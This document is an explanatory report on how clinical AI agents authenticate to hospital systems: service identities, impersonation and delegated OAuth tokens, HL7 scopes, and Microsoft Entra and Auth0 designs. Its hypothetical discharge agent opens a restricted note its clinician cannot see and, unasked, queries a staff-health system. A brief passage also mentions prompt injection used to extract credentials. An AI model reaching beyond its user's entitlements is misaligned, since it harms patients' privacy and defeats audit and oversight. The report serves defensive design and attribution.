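# Service identity or on-behalf-of credentials for clinical AI agents: attributing actions and detecting access the user did not have

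## What does it mean for an agent to act as itself or for a clinician?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step towards a goal and ordinary software carries it out. In a hospital, these steps involve other systems, such as the health record, the laboratory system or the pharmacy queue. Those systems admit callers by identity and log who did what. Their designers planned for people with logins and fixed programs with their own accounts, and an agent working for a clinician doesn't quite fit either category. It can call the laboratory system under its own identity or with authority delegated by the clinician who asked for the work. This choice determines which records the agent can open and whose name appears in the log.

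Many hospitals already face that choice. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Only 17% of the executives thought existing approaches to identity would work without adaptation, according to *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026). The 17% figure calls for some caution because the survey was produced by Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the answer. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) lists the agents' tasks as scheduling, requests for insurers' approval, patient flow and discharge planning.

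### What happens when an agent calls another system

The agent runtime is the software that runs the agent, holds its credentials and makes its calls, including those to the laboratory system. The language model never contacts that system itself. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the runtime and the model interact in a cycle. The runtime passes the user's typed request to the model, together with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns text that selects a tool, such as a search of laboratory results. The runtime then calls the system behind that tool (the downstream system) and passes the result back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model or the runtime's own logic ends the task.

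Kasselman and colleagues forbid the model any access to credentials. Otherwise, someone could plant an instruction in a document the model reads (prompt injection) and get the model to disclose them. This protects the credentials from theft but does little to restrain their use, since the runtime still attaches them to any call the model selects unless another check blocks it. Nor can anyone list those calls in advance. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that you can find every call a conventional service will make by reading its code, whereas a model composes an agent's calls while the agent runs.

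The rules for agents acting as themselves or for a user are new. The document by Kasselman and colleagues is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with a successor draft.

### Credentials, tokens, scopes and entitlements

A credential, such as a password or digital certificate, is what a caller presents to back up its claim to an identifier, or name. People often treat API keys, the long fixed strings that programs send with their calls, as credentials too, but they are poor evidence of who is calling. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that anyone who holds a key can use it. If five agents share one key, they appear to the downstream system as a single caller. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites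 figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and 21.9% treat agents as independent identities.

Sharing a password gives the recipient access to everything it protects. A token, by contrast, is a piece of data, typically signed, that represents a limited permission. The most widely used rules for issuing tokens come from *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012). *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (IETF, 2021) uses the example of a photo-printing service. A customer wants the service to fetch her pictures from a storage site, but doesn't want to give it her password. She logs in to an authorization server, which the storage site trusts to issue tokens and decide what they permit. That server gives the printing service a token for the pictures.

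The token's scope lists the operations it permits. In the 2020 standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, the scope is a string of words separated by spaces, and each service defines what its own words mean. One sample token has the scope "orders profile history". Tokens normally also expire, and another sample in the standard lasts sixty seconds.

Scope and entitlement are different but easy to confuse. An entitlement is a permission that a person or service holds in a given system at a given time, such as a physician's right to open the records of ward 4. That right is stored in the health record's own tables, or in a directory that the health record consults, and it should lapse when the physician moves to ward 6. A token whose scope covers "read clinical notes" permits a kind of operation, but the scope alone does not determine which patients' notes, or which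 types of note, the agent may read. Oswal and Cadeddu similarly criticize gateways that only permit or deny a route, because whether an agent may read a particular class of record depends on the details of the call. Some component therefore has to look up entitlements, and much of the difficulty with clinical agents concerns whose entitlements it looks up.

Permissions can also remain active after the reason for granting them has ended. In September 2024, an AI note-taker joined a virtual hepatology meeting at an Ontario hospital through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The invitation still worked because nobody had withdrawn it, and Brinsa stresses that the episode involved no hacking or forgery.

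### Authentication, authorization and attribution

Authentication establishes who is calling, authorization determines what that caller may do, and attribution determines whose name goes in the record afterwards. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, treats authentication as the "who" that any decision about permission needs. When an agent works for a user, the downstream system, or the authorization server on its behalf, has to authenticate both the agent and the user. It has to confirm that the agent software is what it claims to be, who the user is, and that she meant to delegate some of her authority.

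Attribution tends to get less attention, perhaps because it took almost no extra work with human users. The person who logged in was the person who acted, unless the password was borrowed. With agents, attribution needs separate work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, lists authorization, delegation and logging as distinct areas of interest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the target as knowing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, states that an agent acting for a user is not the user and that the trace has to distinguish them.

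A call can pass authentication and authorization and still leave a misleading log entry. If a physician gives an agent her own login and it requests a patient record she is entitled to see, the system accepts the password, opens the record and logs her name, although she never looked at it. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that such an action looks the same in every downstream log as one the person took herself. A log can also name the agent accurately but omit the physician who made the request. NIST counts the sharing of health information among the activities that need non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot later deny having acted. Neither log would provide that evidence for the physician's part.

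### Service identity, impersonation and delegation

An agent can make its calls under a service identity, an account or credential that belongs to the agent or its platform rather than to a person. The downstream system then treats the agent as the caller and applies the permissions an administrator has given that account. Jones and colleagues note that a party acting on its own behalf is engaged in neither impersonation nor delegation. A service identity used this way fits that description, even when a clinician's request prompted the call.

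In impersonation, the downstream system receives only the user's name and cannot detect that an agent is acting. The crudest form is lending the agent the user's password. A token that names only the clinician also allows impersonation, but the authorization server can restrict it to a few operations, a short period or a single use. Within those restrictions, the downstream system treats the agent's requests as the clinician's own.

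Under delegation, the downstream system receives the identities of both the clinician and the agent. The clinician remains the subject, the party whose authority the agent uses, and the agent is identified as the actor, the party that makes the call on her behalf. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a token that specifies the human, the task, the tools the agent may use for it and an expiry, so that the agent holds a temporary delegation rather than a standing entitlement.

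| Arrangement | Name the downstream system receives | Whose permissions set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Service identity | The agent's | The agent's own |
| Impersonation | The clinician's | The clinician's, narrowed by any limits on the token |
| Delegation | Both | The clinician's, narrowed by the token's scope and by any rules for the agent |

The entry for delegation describes the intended design. Jones and colleagues describe an agent that may call with its own credentials plus an annotation that it is acting for someone else. If the downstream system ignores the annotation when it checks permissions, the agent's own entitlements set the limit. Even a token that correctly names both the agent and the person it acts for can pass on far too much authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom,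 from limiting the authority that passes to each agent.

An "on-behalf-of token" is one that a service obtains by exchanging the user's token and then uses to call another system for that user. South uses "on-behalf-of" for delegation and explicitly contrasts it with impersonation, while Jones and colleagues describe calls in both cases as made on behalf of a user. So a reader can't tell from the term alone whether the downstream system will have any indication that an agent was involved.

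South describes hybrid agents that alternate between independent work and work for a user, so whether such an agent acts as itself or for a clinician depends on the call. A hospital's discharge agent, for example, may use more than one identity.

### Dr Osei and the discharge agent

In a hypothetical case, Dr Osei, a ward physician, asks a discharge agent to prepare one of her patients to go home. She is the originating user, the person whose request started the agent's work. She is allowed to read the ordinary records of patients on her ward, but not restricted behavioural-health notes. She also has no account in the staff-health system, which holds files on hospital employees. The agent can read all three kinds of record under its service identity.

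The agent makes four requests:

- Request 1 reads the patient's laboratory results.
- Request 2 reads a restricted behavioural-health note about the patient.
- Request 3 is a recheck at 02:00 that no clinician asked for.
- Request 4 queries the staff-health system.

Dr Osei could have made Request 1 herself, so the access is unremarkable. The open question is whether the laboratory system's log should record her name, the agent's or both, and whether it has a place for both. Someone reviewing the log a year later may need to know that she asked for the results, that software fetched them, or that she never saw them.

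In Request 2, the service identity can open the note but she cannot. If the call succeeds, it is a crossing, meaning an action an agent carries out for a user that the user's own entitlements would not have allowed. Which set of permissions should the health record check, and does it receive enough information to check the right one? If the agent uses the note to write a discharge summary and gives her the summary, has she in effect read the note?

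Request 3 is a platform action, which the agent or its platform takes without a specific clinician request. Request 1 is clinician-initiated, since anyone can trace it to what Dr Osei asked for. The distinction may be less clear than that, because she did ask for a discharge and someone could argue that a recheck is part of it. If her token is still valid at 02:00, may the agent use it, and would the log then show her reading a chart at that hour? *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for organisations to have a clear policy for when an agent outlives the session that authorised it, under which the credentials might expire, transfer or require fresh authorisation.

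The agent can make Request 4 even if no developer coded it, because the model can choose the staff-health system from its available tools. Dr Osei has no entitlements in that system, and it has no entry for her that would record a refusal. If the agent calls under its service identity, the system receives a valid credential with sufficient permission and answers the query. How would anyone find out afterwards that Dr Osei could never have logged in herself?

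## How does an agent act under its own service identity?

Hospital record systems already give access to software that runs with no user present. HL7 is the standards body behind FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging health records. Its *Smart App Launch Implementation Guide* gives the examples of a monitor that reviews incoming laboratory results and raises alerts, and a wall display that queries the health record every minute for bed use. HL7 calls its rules for such programs SMART Backend Services. The examples are all fixed programs, but an agent can use the same rules, because a caller proves its identity and obtains a token in the same way regardless of whether a developer or a model chose the call.

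### Registration and pre-authorization

The hospital makes most of the decisions before the agent sends anything. The agent's operator generates a public key and a private key. The agent runtime keeps the private key and signs messages with it, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. The operator registers the public key with the hospital's authorization server, which assigns the agent a client ID. In HL7's *SMART App Launch*, the strongly preferred method is to register a web address where the server can fetch the public key, so that the operator can replace the key without registering again.

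Registration also determines what the agent may do. HL7 calls a registered agent "pre-authorized" because the server has already linked it to certain data and no person approves its individual requests. HL7 lets each record system set how finely those permissions distinguish between patients or types of note. Epic, a major vendor of health record systems, requires a hospital administrator to map the agent's client ID to an Epic user account, which Epic uses to audit the agent's calls. The agent can't get a token until the administrator has done this.

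### Request 3 at two in the morning

At 02:00 the discharge agent rechecks the laboratory results of Dr Osei's patient, although no clinician asked it to. The runtime first writes a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short set of named fields, and signs it with the private key. This JWT only authenticates the agent. HL7 requires the JWT to expire within five minutes and to contain a value that the agent uses only once. The authorization server rejects a value it has already seen from the same agent, so someone who copies a used JWT can't authenticate with it.

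The runtime posts the signed JWT to the authorization server in a client-credentials request, the OAuth procedure for a program that requests access for itself. The request includes the scope the agent wants, such as "system/Observation.rs". Here, "system" means that the access belongs to the program rather than to a user, "Observation" is FHIR's record type for laboratory results and other measurements, and "r" and "s" permit reading and searching. The server checks the signature against the registered key, confirms that the scope falls within the pre-authorization, and returns an access token.

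HL7 doesn't prescribe a format for the access token. If the server follows the standard format defined by Bertocci, in *RFC 9068*, the two tokens for Request 3 would contain roughly this:

| Field | Signed JWT, sent to the authorization server | Access token, sent to the laboratory system |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | discharge-agent | the hospital's authorization server |
| Subject | discharge-agent | discharge-agent |
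| Client ID | (none) | discharge-agent |
| Audience | the authorization server | the laboratory system |
| Scope | (none) | system/Observation.rs |
| Issued at | (none) | 02:00:00 |
| Expires | 02:05:00 at the latest | 02:05:00 |
| Unique ID | a single-use value | another unique value |

When no user takes part, Bertocci recommends that the subject field identify the client application. This is accurate for Request 3, where a machine acted without being asked. But if the agent also used this arrangement for Request 1, the results Dr Osei did ask for, the tokens would differ only in their times and unique values, and the laboratory system could not distinguish her request from the platform's own recheck.

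The access token also permits much more than Request 3 needs. It has no field for the patient, so a token obtained to check one patient's potassium works for every observation within the agent's pre-authorization. HL7 allows a scope to specify a category, which could restrict the agent to laboratory observations and exclude blood pressures, for example. Only the hospital's policy for that agent could limit access to particular patients.

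Making access tokens expire quickly limits some of the risk. HL7 recommends that tokens last 300 seconds and no longer. It also advises against refresh tokens, which let a program renew its access, so an agent that needs more time has to authenticate again. But the token in a sample response from Epic's documentation lasts 3,600 seconds, twelve times HL7's recommended maximum. Epic acknowledges that its implementation differs from HL7's profile in some respects.

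Permissions that are too narrow can hide clinically important results from an agent. HL7 warns that a server may omit results that the underlying policy excludes and still report the search as successful. A discharge agent could then mistake the shortened list for a complete one and miss an abnormal result. Hospitals therefore have a clinical reason to grant an agent broad permissions, despite the security reason for keeping them narrow.

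### Adding the clinician's name by other means

HL7 also defines scopes that begin with "user/" and limit a program to what a particular person may access. They normally require that person to take part in the authorization. In the January 2023 ballot, a commenter asked whether a backend service could request them, arguing that they would be preferable for security when a program acts for a user. HL7 voted 13 to 0 to accept the request for clarification, with modifications. Under the current text, user scopes are "not prohibited" but need "out-of-band coordination" to establish which user applies. Nothing in the client-credentials exchange identifies Dr Osei, so the hospital and the vendor have to agree on another way to do so.

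Elation Health's *User impersonation* documents one such method for a commercial record system. The service account adds a header with the physician's numeric ID to its request, and the system processes the request as if she had made it. The token must include a special scope for acting as a user, and the physician must be active and belong to a practice that the token covers. None of these conditions requires evidence that she asked for anything.

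HL7's *Security for Scalable Registration, Authentication, and Authorization* defines a more standard place for the name. A program making a client-credentials request can add a block to its signed JWT with the name of the human or non-human requestor, and must include the name if it knows it. The signature proves that the holder of the agent's private key wrote "Dr Osei" in the block, not that Dr Osei made the request. The name is still better than none because it gives an investigator someone to ask.

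### Giving each agent its own identity

A hospital's agents also use email, calendars and cloud storage, which HL7's rules don't cover. General identity platforms now offer accounts designed for agents. In Entra, Microsoft's directory service, a template called a blueprint holds the credentials for all agents of one kind, and each agent identity has no password or key of its own.

Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes how such an agent obtains a token as itself. The blueprint authenticates to Entra, specifies one of its agents and receives an intermediate token. The agent identity presents this token, and Entra checks that it came from the agent's own blueprint before issuing an access token for the downstream system. The subject of the access token is the agent. Microsoft describes the blueprint as "impersonating" the agent, but this does not involve impersonating a clinician.

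With this design, an administrator can disable every discharge agent at once or withdraw a single permission from all of them. But anyone who steals a blueprint's credentials can obtain tokens for all of its agents. Microsoft therefore advises separate blueprints for agents that run on separate platforms or under different teams.

Microsoft recommends one identity per agent role, so that actions can be traced to a particular agent in the logs and each agent can have different permissions. Ten copies of the same discharge agent can share an identity, and Microsoft advises against creating a new identity for every meeting or document. Departments can have separate identities where their permissions differ. For example, a hospital could give ward 4's discharge agent an identity that can't open ward 6's records.

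Giving an agent its own identity is not enough if it can still take on a person's permissions. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* distinguishes between giving an agent an identity that belongs to no human and ensuring that it never inherits a human's permissions. On a badly configured cloud account, an agent could switch from its own identity into an administrator's role and do everything that role allows. AWS recommends tagging agent roles and setting an organisation-wide rule that blocks tagged agents from taking on human operators' roles. It also warns against sharing one service account among several agents, which makes actions harder to attribute, just as a shared API key does.

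Some platforms avoid giving the agent a stored secret. Oswal and Cadeddu use workload identity, in which the platform checks properties that the running program can't choose for itself, such as what it is and where it runs, and issues a credential based on them. The credential expires within minutes, and the operator revokes access by not issuing another. To stop an agent sooner, their system also checks a kill switch before authorizing each action. Oswal and Cadeddu note that workload identity establishes which program is calling, which isn't sufficient when a model decides what the program does.

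One of the better reasons to give an agent its own service identity is that the hospital can disable it without locking out a clinician, which it couldn't do if the agent ran on a clinician's login. The agent can also keep running overnight or after a clinician changes jobs. Its account name shows that a machine made the request, as long as the log distinguishes agents from other identities. Microsoft's audit logs don't separate them by default.

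### A person answerable for the agent

An account that nobody is responsible for can easily remain after it is no longer needed. Microsoft Entra requires every new agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose. The sponsor decides whether the hospital still needs the agent and, during a security incident, may determine whether its behaviour was expected. A separate, optional technical owner can manage the agent's credentials and configuration. If a user creates an agent through an application and nobody specifies a sponsor, Entra makes that user the sponsor.

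Microsoft also advises organisations to arrange a successor when a sponsor moves or leaves. A sponsor's review should catch leftover tools like the Ontario note-taker.

The sponsor's name does not identify who asked for a particular piece of work. If the ward manager sponsors the discharge agent, the directory lists the manager whether Dr Osei, one of her colleagues or nobody prompted a given call.

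### Permissions broad enough for every user

Suppose physicians on six wards share one discharge agent, and each physician may open only her own ward's records. The agent needs access to all six wards, so it can always open five wards' records that the physician using it can't. Similarly, if a psychiatrist needs the agent to read restricted behavioural-health notes for her discharges, it still has that permission when Dr Osei uses it, which makes Request 2 possible.

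The agent needs every permission that any of its users' tasks requires. A call made for Dr Osei should use only permissions that both she and the agent have, but the downstream system can't determine which those are if nothing tells it that the call is for her.

Vendors sometimes request extensive permissions. In its *Epic on FHIR Integration Guide*, Vital asks hospitals connecting its software to Epic for a background user whose permissions typically include patient search, results, chart review, notes, medications and care plans. A product that summarises charts may well need all of these, but they become a problem when the same account serves people with different entitlements.

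The agent runtime could check Dr Osei's entitlements before each call. But Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside an agent's own process structurally the weakest kind, because the same failure can affect both the agent and the check. Separate identities for each ward would narrow the gap between the agent's access and the clinician's without relying on the runtime, but would add accounts to administer. They also would not account for differences in access between two clinicians on the same ward.

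### Nine agents at a health-technology company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine autonomous agents in production at a company whose subsidiaries serve major hospital networks. The agents ran on virtual machines under OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives agents unrestricted command-line access and lets them edit their own instructions. They needed credentials for outside services such as the model provider, a code repository and messaging tools.

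On 11 March 2026, an audit of the fleet found four high-severity problems, all involving exposed credentials, on three of the nine machines. On one machine, a command-line startup file contained 12 exported credentials, including a GitHub access token and credentials for AWS's model service. Any process on that machine could also read its main configuration file, which stored the agent's credentials. A second machine's configuration file was exposed in the same way, and a third machine had an AWS key in its startup file. The company fixed all four problems that day, but medium-severity findings about other credential files on two machines remained open. The other six machines had no findings above low severity.

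A dedicated service account gives reliable attribution only while its credentials stay private. If an intruder had used one of the keys, the log of the service that key opened would have recorded the intruder's actions as the agent's.

Maiti's remedy has four layers:

- A sandbox separates each agent from the machine's operating system.
- A credential proxy, running beside the agent in its own container, holds the keys.
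- Network rules limit each agent to a list of approved destinations.
- Labels in the prompt mark who sent a message and which content the model should not trust.

The proxy is the layer most relevant to credentials. The agent sends it a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. An attacker who takes over the agent can't read the key but can still send requests through the proxy, within its limits on rate, destination and size. Those limits don't restrict which patients' records a request can open.

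The evidence for this design is thinner than the abstract suggests. Maiti reports a 90-day deployment, but the dated changes to the machines span 34 days, from 3 February to 9 March. Maiti also calls the full four-layer version the "current migration target", so the audit figures come from the older virtual machines and can't show how well the proxy works in practice. The reasoning is still sound, because a key that never enters the agent's container can't end up in its startup file.

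Another agent, nicknamed Tony, carried out the audit, which required remote access to all nine machines. Maiti acknowledges that this access makes Tony the most valuable target in the fleet. The company records Tony's actions in logs that Tony can't modify or delete, and Maiti suggests that future designs could separate permission to scan from permission to make repairs.

The prompt labels tell the model the sender's identity, so that a stranger can't pass as an agent's owner by changing a display name. Maiti describes no step that passes this identity on to the systems the agent calls, so those systems would still receive only the agent's credentials, whoever sent the message.

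## How does an agent act with a clinician's delegated credentials?

Delegated credentials begin with the clinician's login. When Dr Osei opens the discharge agent, the hospital's authorization server checks her password or badge and gives the agent's application an access token to act for her. Under HL7's rules, the application can also request an ID token, a signed record of who logged in that links to her practitioner record. The ID token is better evidence of her identity than a name the agent writes into its request, because the authorization server created the token after checking who she was.

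### Scopes limited by the clinician's permissions

Because Dr Osei has logged in, the agent can request HL7's "user/" scopes. With "user/Observation.rs", it can read and search observations, but only those she could open herself. Even "user/*.cruds", which covers every type of record and every operation, gives the agent no more access than she has.

Delegated credentials solve the main problem with a service account shared by six wards, since each physician's token opens only the records that physician may see. They should also stop Request 2. Even if the agent's scope covers clinical notes in general, the agent can't open restricted behavioural-health notes because Dr Osei can't. HL7 allows the record system to refuse such a request or silently omit the note, as it can with a service account. Refusing is safer for the patient because the agent can then report that something is missing.

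All of this depends on the record system actually checking her permissions, since the scope doesn't contain them.

Scopes that begin with "patient/" limit access to one patient. If Dr Osei launches the agent from her patient's chart, the record system can return that patient's ID with the token and restrict the token to that patient. "patient/Observation.rs" fits Request 1 better than "user/Observation.rs", which HL7 suggests for reading new laboratory results across a whole patient population.

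### Exchanging her token for one the laboratory accepts

The audience field in the token from Dr Osei's login identifies the discharge agent's application, so the laboratory system should reject the token. Some services forward the user's token anyway, a disputed practice. OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard, lets the agent runtime trade her token for one that the laboratory system will accept.

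The runtime sends the authorization server a request with these main parameters:

- `subject_token` is Dr Osei's token, which identifies the person whose authority the agent wants to use.
- `actor_token` is the agent's own token, which identifies the party that will use the new token. It is optional.
- `audience` is the name of the system the agent wants to call, here the laboratory system. This is optional too, and a similar parameter called `resource` takes the system's web address instead.
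- `scope` lists the operations the agent wants to perform, and is also optional.

The authorization server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token. Its response must include the granted scope if that differs from the one requested. Jones and colleagues let each deployment decide whether the agent must also authenticate itself, but warn that without authentication anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

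An agent that requests access to several systems at once can get more access than it needs, because the request covers every listed scope at every listed system. For example, if an agent needs to read from the laboratory and write to the pharmacy queue, but lists both systems and both operations in one request, it also asks to write to the laboratory and read from the pharmacy queue. Using a separate exchange for each system avoids this.

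### Two tokens for Request 1

RFC 8693 leaves the meaning of scopes to each service, so a hospital could use HL7's scopes in an exchange. With impersonation semantics, the decoded token for Request 1 might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "hospital-authorization-server",
  "aud": "laboratory-system",
  "exp": 1796133900,
  "scope": "user/Observation.rs",
  "sub": "dr.osei"
}
```

With delegation semantics, it has one more field:

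```json
{
  "iss": "hospital-authorization-server",
  "aud": "laboratory-system",
  "exp": 1796133900,
  "scope": "user/Observation.rs",
  "sub": "dr.osei",
  "act": { "sub": "discharge-agent" }
}
```

In both tokens, `sub` identifies the subject, Dr Osei. The expiry time is given in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 14:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. The `act` field identifies the actor, so the laboratory system can log both names and apply different rules to the subject and the actor. For example, it could let Dr Osei amend a result but refuse the same change from an agent acting for her.

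The `act` field contains only details that identify the actor, though it can also list earlier actors when work passes through several services. The expiry and audience apply to the token as a whole.

Some tokens without `act` still reveal the agent. Jones and colleagues define a separate `client_id` field for the program that requested the token. If the impersonation token above also had `"client_id": "discharge-agent"`, a laboratory system that checked this field could tell that software was involved.

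### Checking that the agent may act for her

An authorization server shouldn't let a program act for Dr Osei just because it has her token. The server can restrict who acts for her by putting a `may_act` field in her login token. If that field contains `{"sub": "discharge-agent"}`, the server can accept an exchange request from the discharge agent and reject one from a billing agent. The `may_act` field identifies a party eligible to act for her, while `act` appears in the new token once that party has received her authority.

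Jones and colleagues make `may_act` optional, and the server can apply it to impersonation as well as delegation. `may_act` identifies the permitted agent but not the task, so it would not limit the discharge agent to one patient or one afternoon.

### Why the actor token matters

In an appendix to the standard, Jones and colleagues write that "delegation is impossible with only a subject_token and no actor_token". The subject token shows whose authority the agent is requesting but doesn't identify the agent, so the server has no verified name to put in `act`.

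The claim in the appendix holds when the subject token is the only evidence of identity in the request, but it is too strong as a general rule because the agent may identify itself in another way. Auth0's *On-Behalf-Of Token Exchange* describes a commercial identity service where the request has a subject token and no actor token. The program making the exchange authenticates with its own credentials, and its identity then appears in the new token's `act` field. Sending an actor token does not guarantee delegation either, because the standard lets the authorization server decide whether to issue a token that names both the user and the agent.

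The label "on-behalf-of" on a product does not establish whether its tokens name the agent or whether a human is involved. Ping Identity, another vendor, documents token exchange with both impersonation and delegation, and describes the `act` field as part of the token that delegation produces. Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol* includes the parameter `requested_token_use=on_behalf_of` in a request where the "user" is an account created for the agent and no human takes part. A hospital choosing a product would learn more by asking the vendor for a decoded token and checking whether it names the agent.

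### How Microsoft Entra does it

Entra, the directory service whose agent blueprints hold credentials for groups of agents, has its own on-behalf-of procedure. It doesn't use RFC 8693's request format, although the two inputs are similar. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* sets out the steps, which for Request 1 would be:

1. Dr Osei logs in to the agent's application and receives a token, which Microsoft calls Tc. Its audience is the discharge agent's blueprint.
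2. The application sends Tc to the blueprint.
3. The blueprint obtains an intermediate token for the discharge agent, as it does when the agent calls as itself. Microsoft calls this token T1.
4. The agent sends both tokens to Entra and requests access to the laboratory system. Tc represents Dr Osei, and T1 authenticates the agent.
5. Entra checks both tokens, including that T1 belongs to this blueprint and this agent, and returns an access token for the laboratory system.

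The resulting token identifies both parties without using `act`. According to Microsoft's list of token fields, `oid` contains the user's ID, and `azp` (or `appid` in older tokens) contains the agent's. The `xms_act_fct` field includes the value 11 if the actor is an agent identity. Microsoft also uses `azp` in ordinary tokens to identify the calling application, so a laboratory system that already logs `azp` would record the discharge agent's ID. The system would have to read `xms_act_fct` or look up the ID to determine that it belongs to an AI agent. A system that logs only `oid` would record only Dr Osei's ID.

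Microsoft's documentation isn't entirely consistent about which entity is the actor. Its list of token fields identifies the agent identity as the actor, while its general page on agent tokens describes the blueprint as the acting entity when an agent works for a user. That page also recommends using `azp` to identify the requesting agent identity in audit records, so the list of fields is probably the safer guide.

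#### Permission in advance

An administrator decides whether the discharge agent may read laboratory results for Dr Osei. The agent can't request her consent on screen, because an agent identity that tries to open an interactive consent screen gets an error. The administrator grants the permissions to the blueprint and configures them so that its agents inherit them. This makes it easier to run many agents, but one administrator's decision then covers every physician who uses any of them. Each physician's own permissions still limit what an agent can access for them.

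#### Whose access policy applies

Conditional Access is Entra's system of rules for granting or refusing tokens. For example, a rule might require staff to confirm their login with a second device. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that these rules evaluate the token's subject. When the agent works on behalf of Dr Osei, the subject is Dr Osei.

Suppose a hospital administrator blocks the discharge agent from the staff-health system with a rule assigned to the agent's identity. The administrator could easily overlook that this rule applies when the agent calls as itself but not when it calls on behalf of a physician. To restrict those calls, the hospital has to assign a rule to the physicians or withhold the delegated permission from the agent. Network rules have a similar limitation because they check where the physician signs in, not where the agent runs. A physician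 who signs in from the hospital's network can satisfy a rule requiring that network even if the agent runs in a vendor's data centre.

Conditional Access also has no effect on calls that don't use an Entra token. An agent with an API key for the pharmacy queue can call it without triggering any of these rules.

#### What changed in the 2026 documentation

Microsoft revised its documentation on 11 August 2026 to make explicit that agent identities, like their blueprints, can't ask users for consent interactively, according to *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026) on Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to the documentation. A hospital that had planned to ask each physician for permission would need an administrator to grant it in advance.

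Another revision corrected the audience of T1. The older text listed the blueprint as the audience of both Tc and T1. In the new text, as Entra Diff shows, the blueprint is still Tc's audience, but T1's is Entra's token-exchange service, and Entra checks T1's connection to the blueprint through other fields. Entra rejects Tc if its audience is wrong.

Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* also lists 2026 revisions to the Conditional Access pages, clarifying that selecting an agent identity in a policy doesn't cover on-behalf-of calls. These revisions are to the instructions, and Entra may have behaved this way all along. But administrators who wrote policies from the earlier pages have reason to check those policies.

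### Where Auth0 puts the agent

Auth0 follows RFC 8693 more closely than Entra and uses `act`. Auth0's documentation for agents, a feature Auth0 still labels as early access, puts the agent's ID in a different place depending on how it obtained the token:

- When the agent calls as itself, its ID is in `sub`, and the token has no user.
- When a user logs in directly through the agent's application, the user is in `sub` and the agent is in `act`.
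- When the agent exchanges a user's token, the user remains in `sub` and the agent is in `act`, with the application where the user first logged in nested inside.

An ID such as "agt_1a2b3c" doesn't necessarily identify the actor to the laboratory system as an AI agent. Auth0 can add fields that label the subject as a user and the actor as an AI agent, but the hospital has to turn them on separately for each downstream system. Auth0 warns that software that reads `sub` may need changes first, since it may treat every subject as a person.

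The permissions in the new token follow the user's roles, so an agent acting for Dr Osei should get only the access her role allows. As with Entra, she isn't asked for consent during the exchange. Auth0 treats the program making the exchange as the organisation's own and instructs administrators to skip user consent for it.

The labels come from a draft standard. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes them because RFC 8693 introduced `act` without giving the industry a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token. Entra and Auth0 illustrate the problem, since a laboratory system that accepts tokens from both has to look for the agent in two places:

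| Arrangement | Evidence of the agent in the request | User in the new token | Agent in the new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 impersonation example | None | `sub` | Absent |
| RFC 8693 delegation example | `actor_token` | `sub` | `act` |
| Entra on-behalf-of | T1, used to authenticate the agent | `oid` | `azp` or `appid` |
| Auth0 on-behalf-of | The agent's client credentials | `sub` | `act` |

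### A delegation signed by the clinician

In every arrangement described so far, the evidence of delegation comes from the authorization server. If someone later asks whether Dr Osei meant the discharge agent to act for her, the token shows only that the server allowed it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes stronger evidence that uses three tokens.

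The user's ID token is the kind people already use for everyday logins. An agent-ID token describes the agent, with anything from a unique identifier to its capabilities and known limitations. The user also signs a new kind of token, called a delegation token. It refers to the other two, for example by including a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a token's contents), so that any attempt to attach it to a different agent can be detected. It can also list the agent's goal, the limits on what it may do, an expiry time and an address where a service can check whether the user has revoked the token. Before allowing access, the laboratory system would verify that the delegation token refers to a valid user and a valid agent.

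South and colleagues give a medical example of why the agent's limitations belong in the exchange. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal treats it as a fully capable physician. The record includes a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only process text. It produces a diagnosis from the text alone, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If the exchange had included this limitation, the portal could have flagged the video for human review. The `act` claim wouldn't have prevented this error, because it identifies the agent without describing what the agent can do.

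The clinician's signature is the most attractive part of the proposal and probably the hardest to put into practice. Dr Osei would need a private key and would have to use it deliberately. If the agent runtime held her key and signed for her whenever a task began, the signature would prove little more than a server's token does. If she had to approve every task on her phone, she might start approving them without reading. South and colleagues acknowledge this danger, called prompt fatigue, and suggest using fixed rules for routine access and asking the user only about unusual or sensitive requests.

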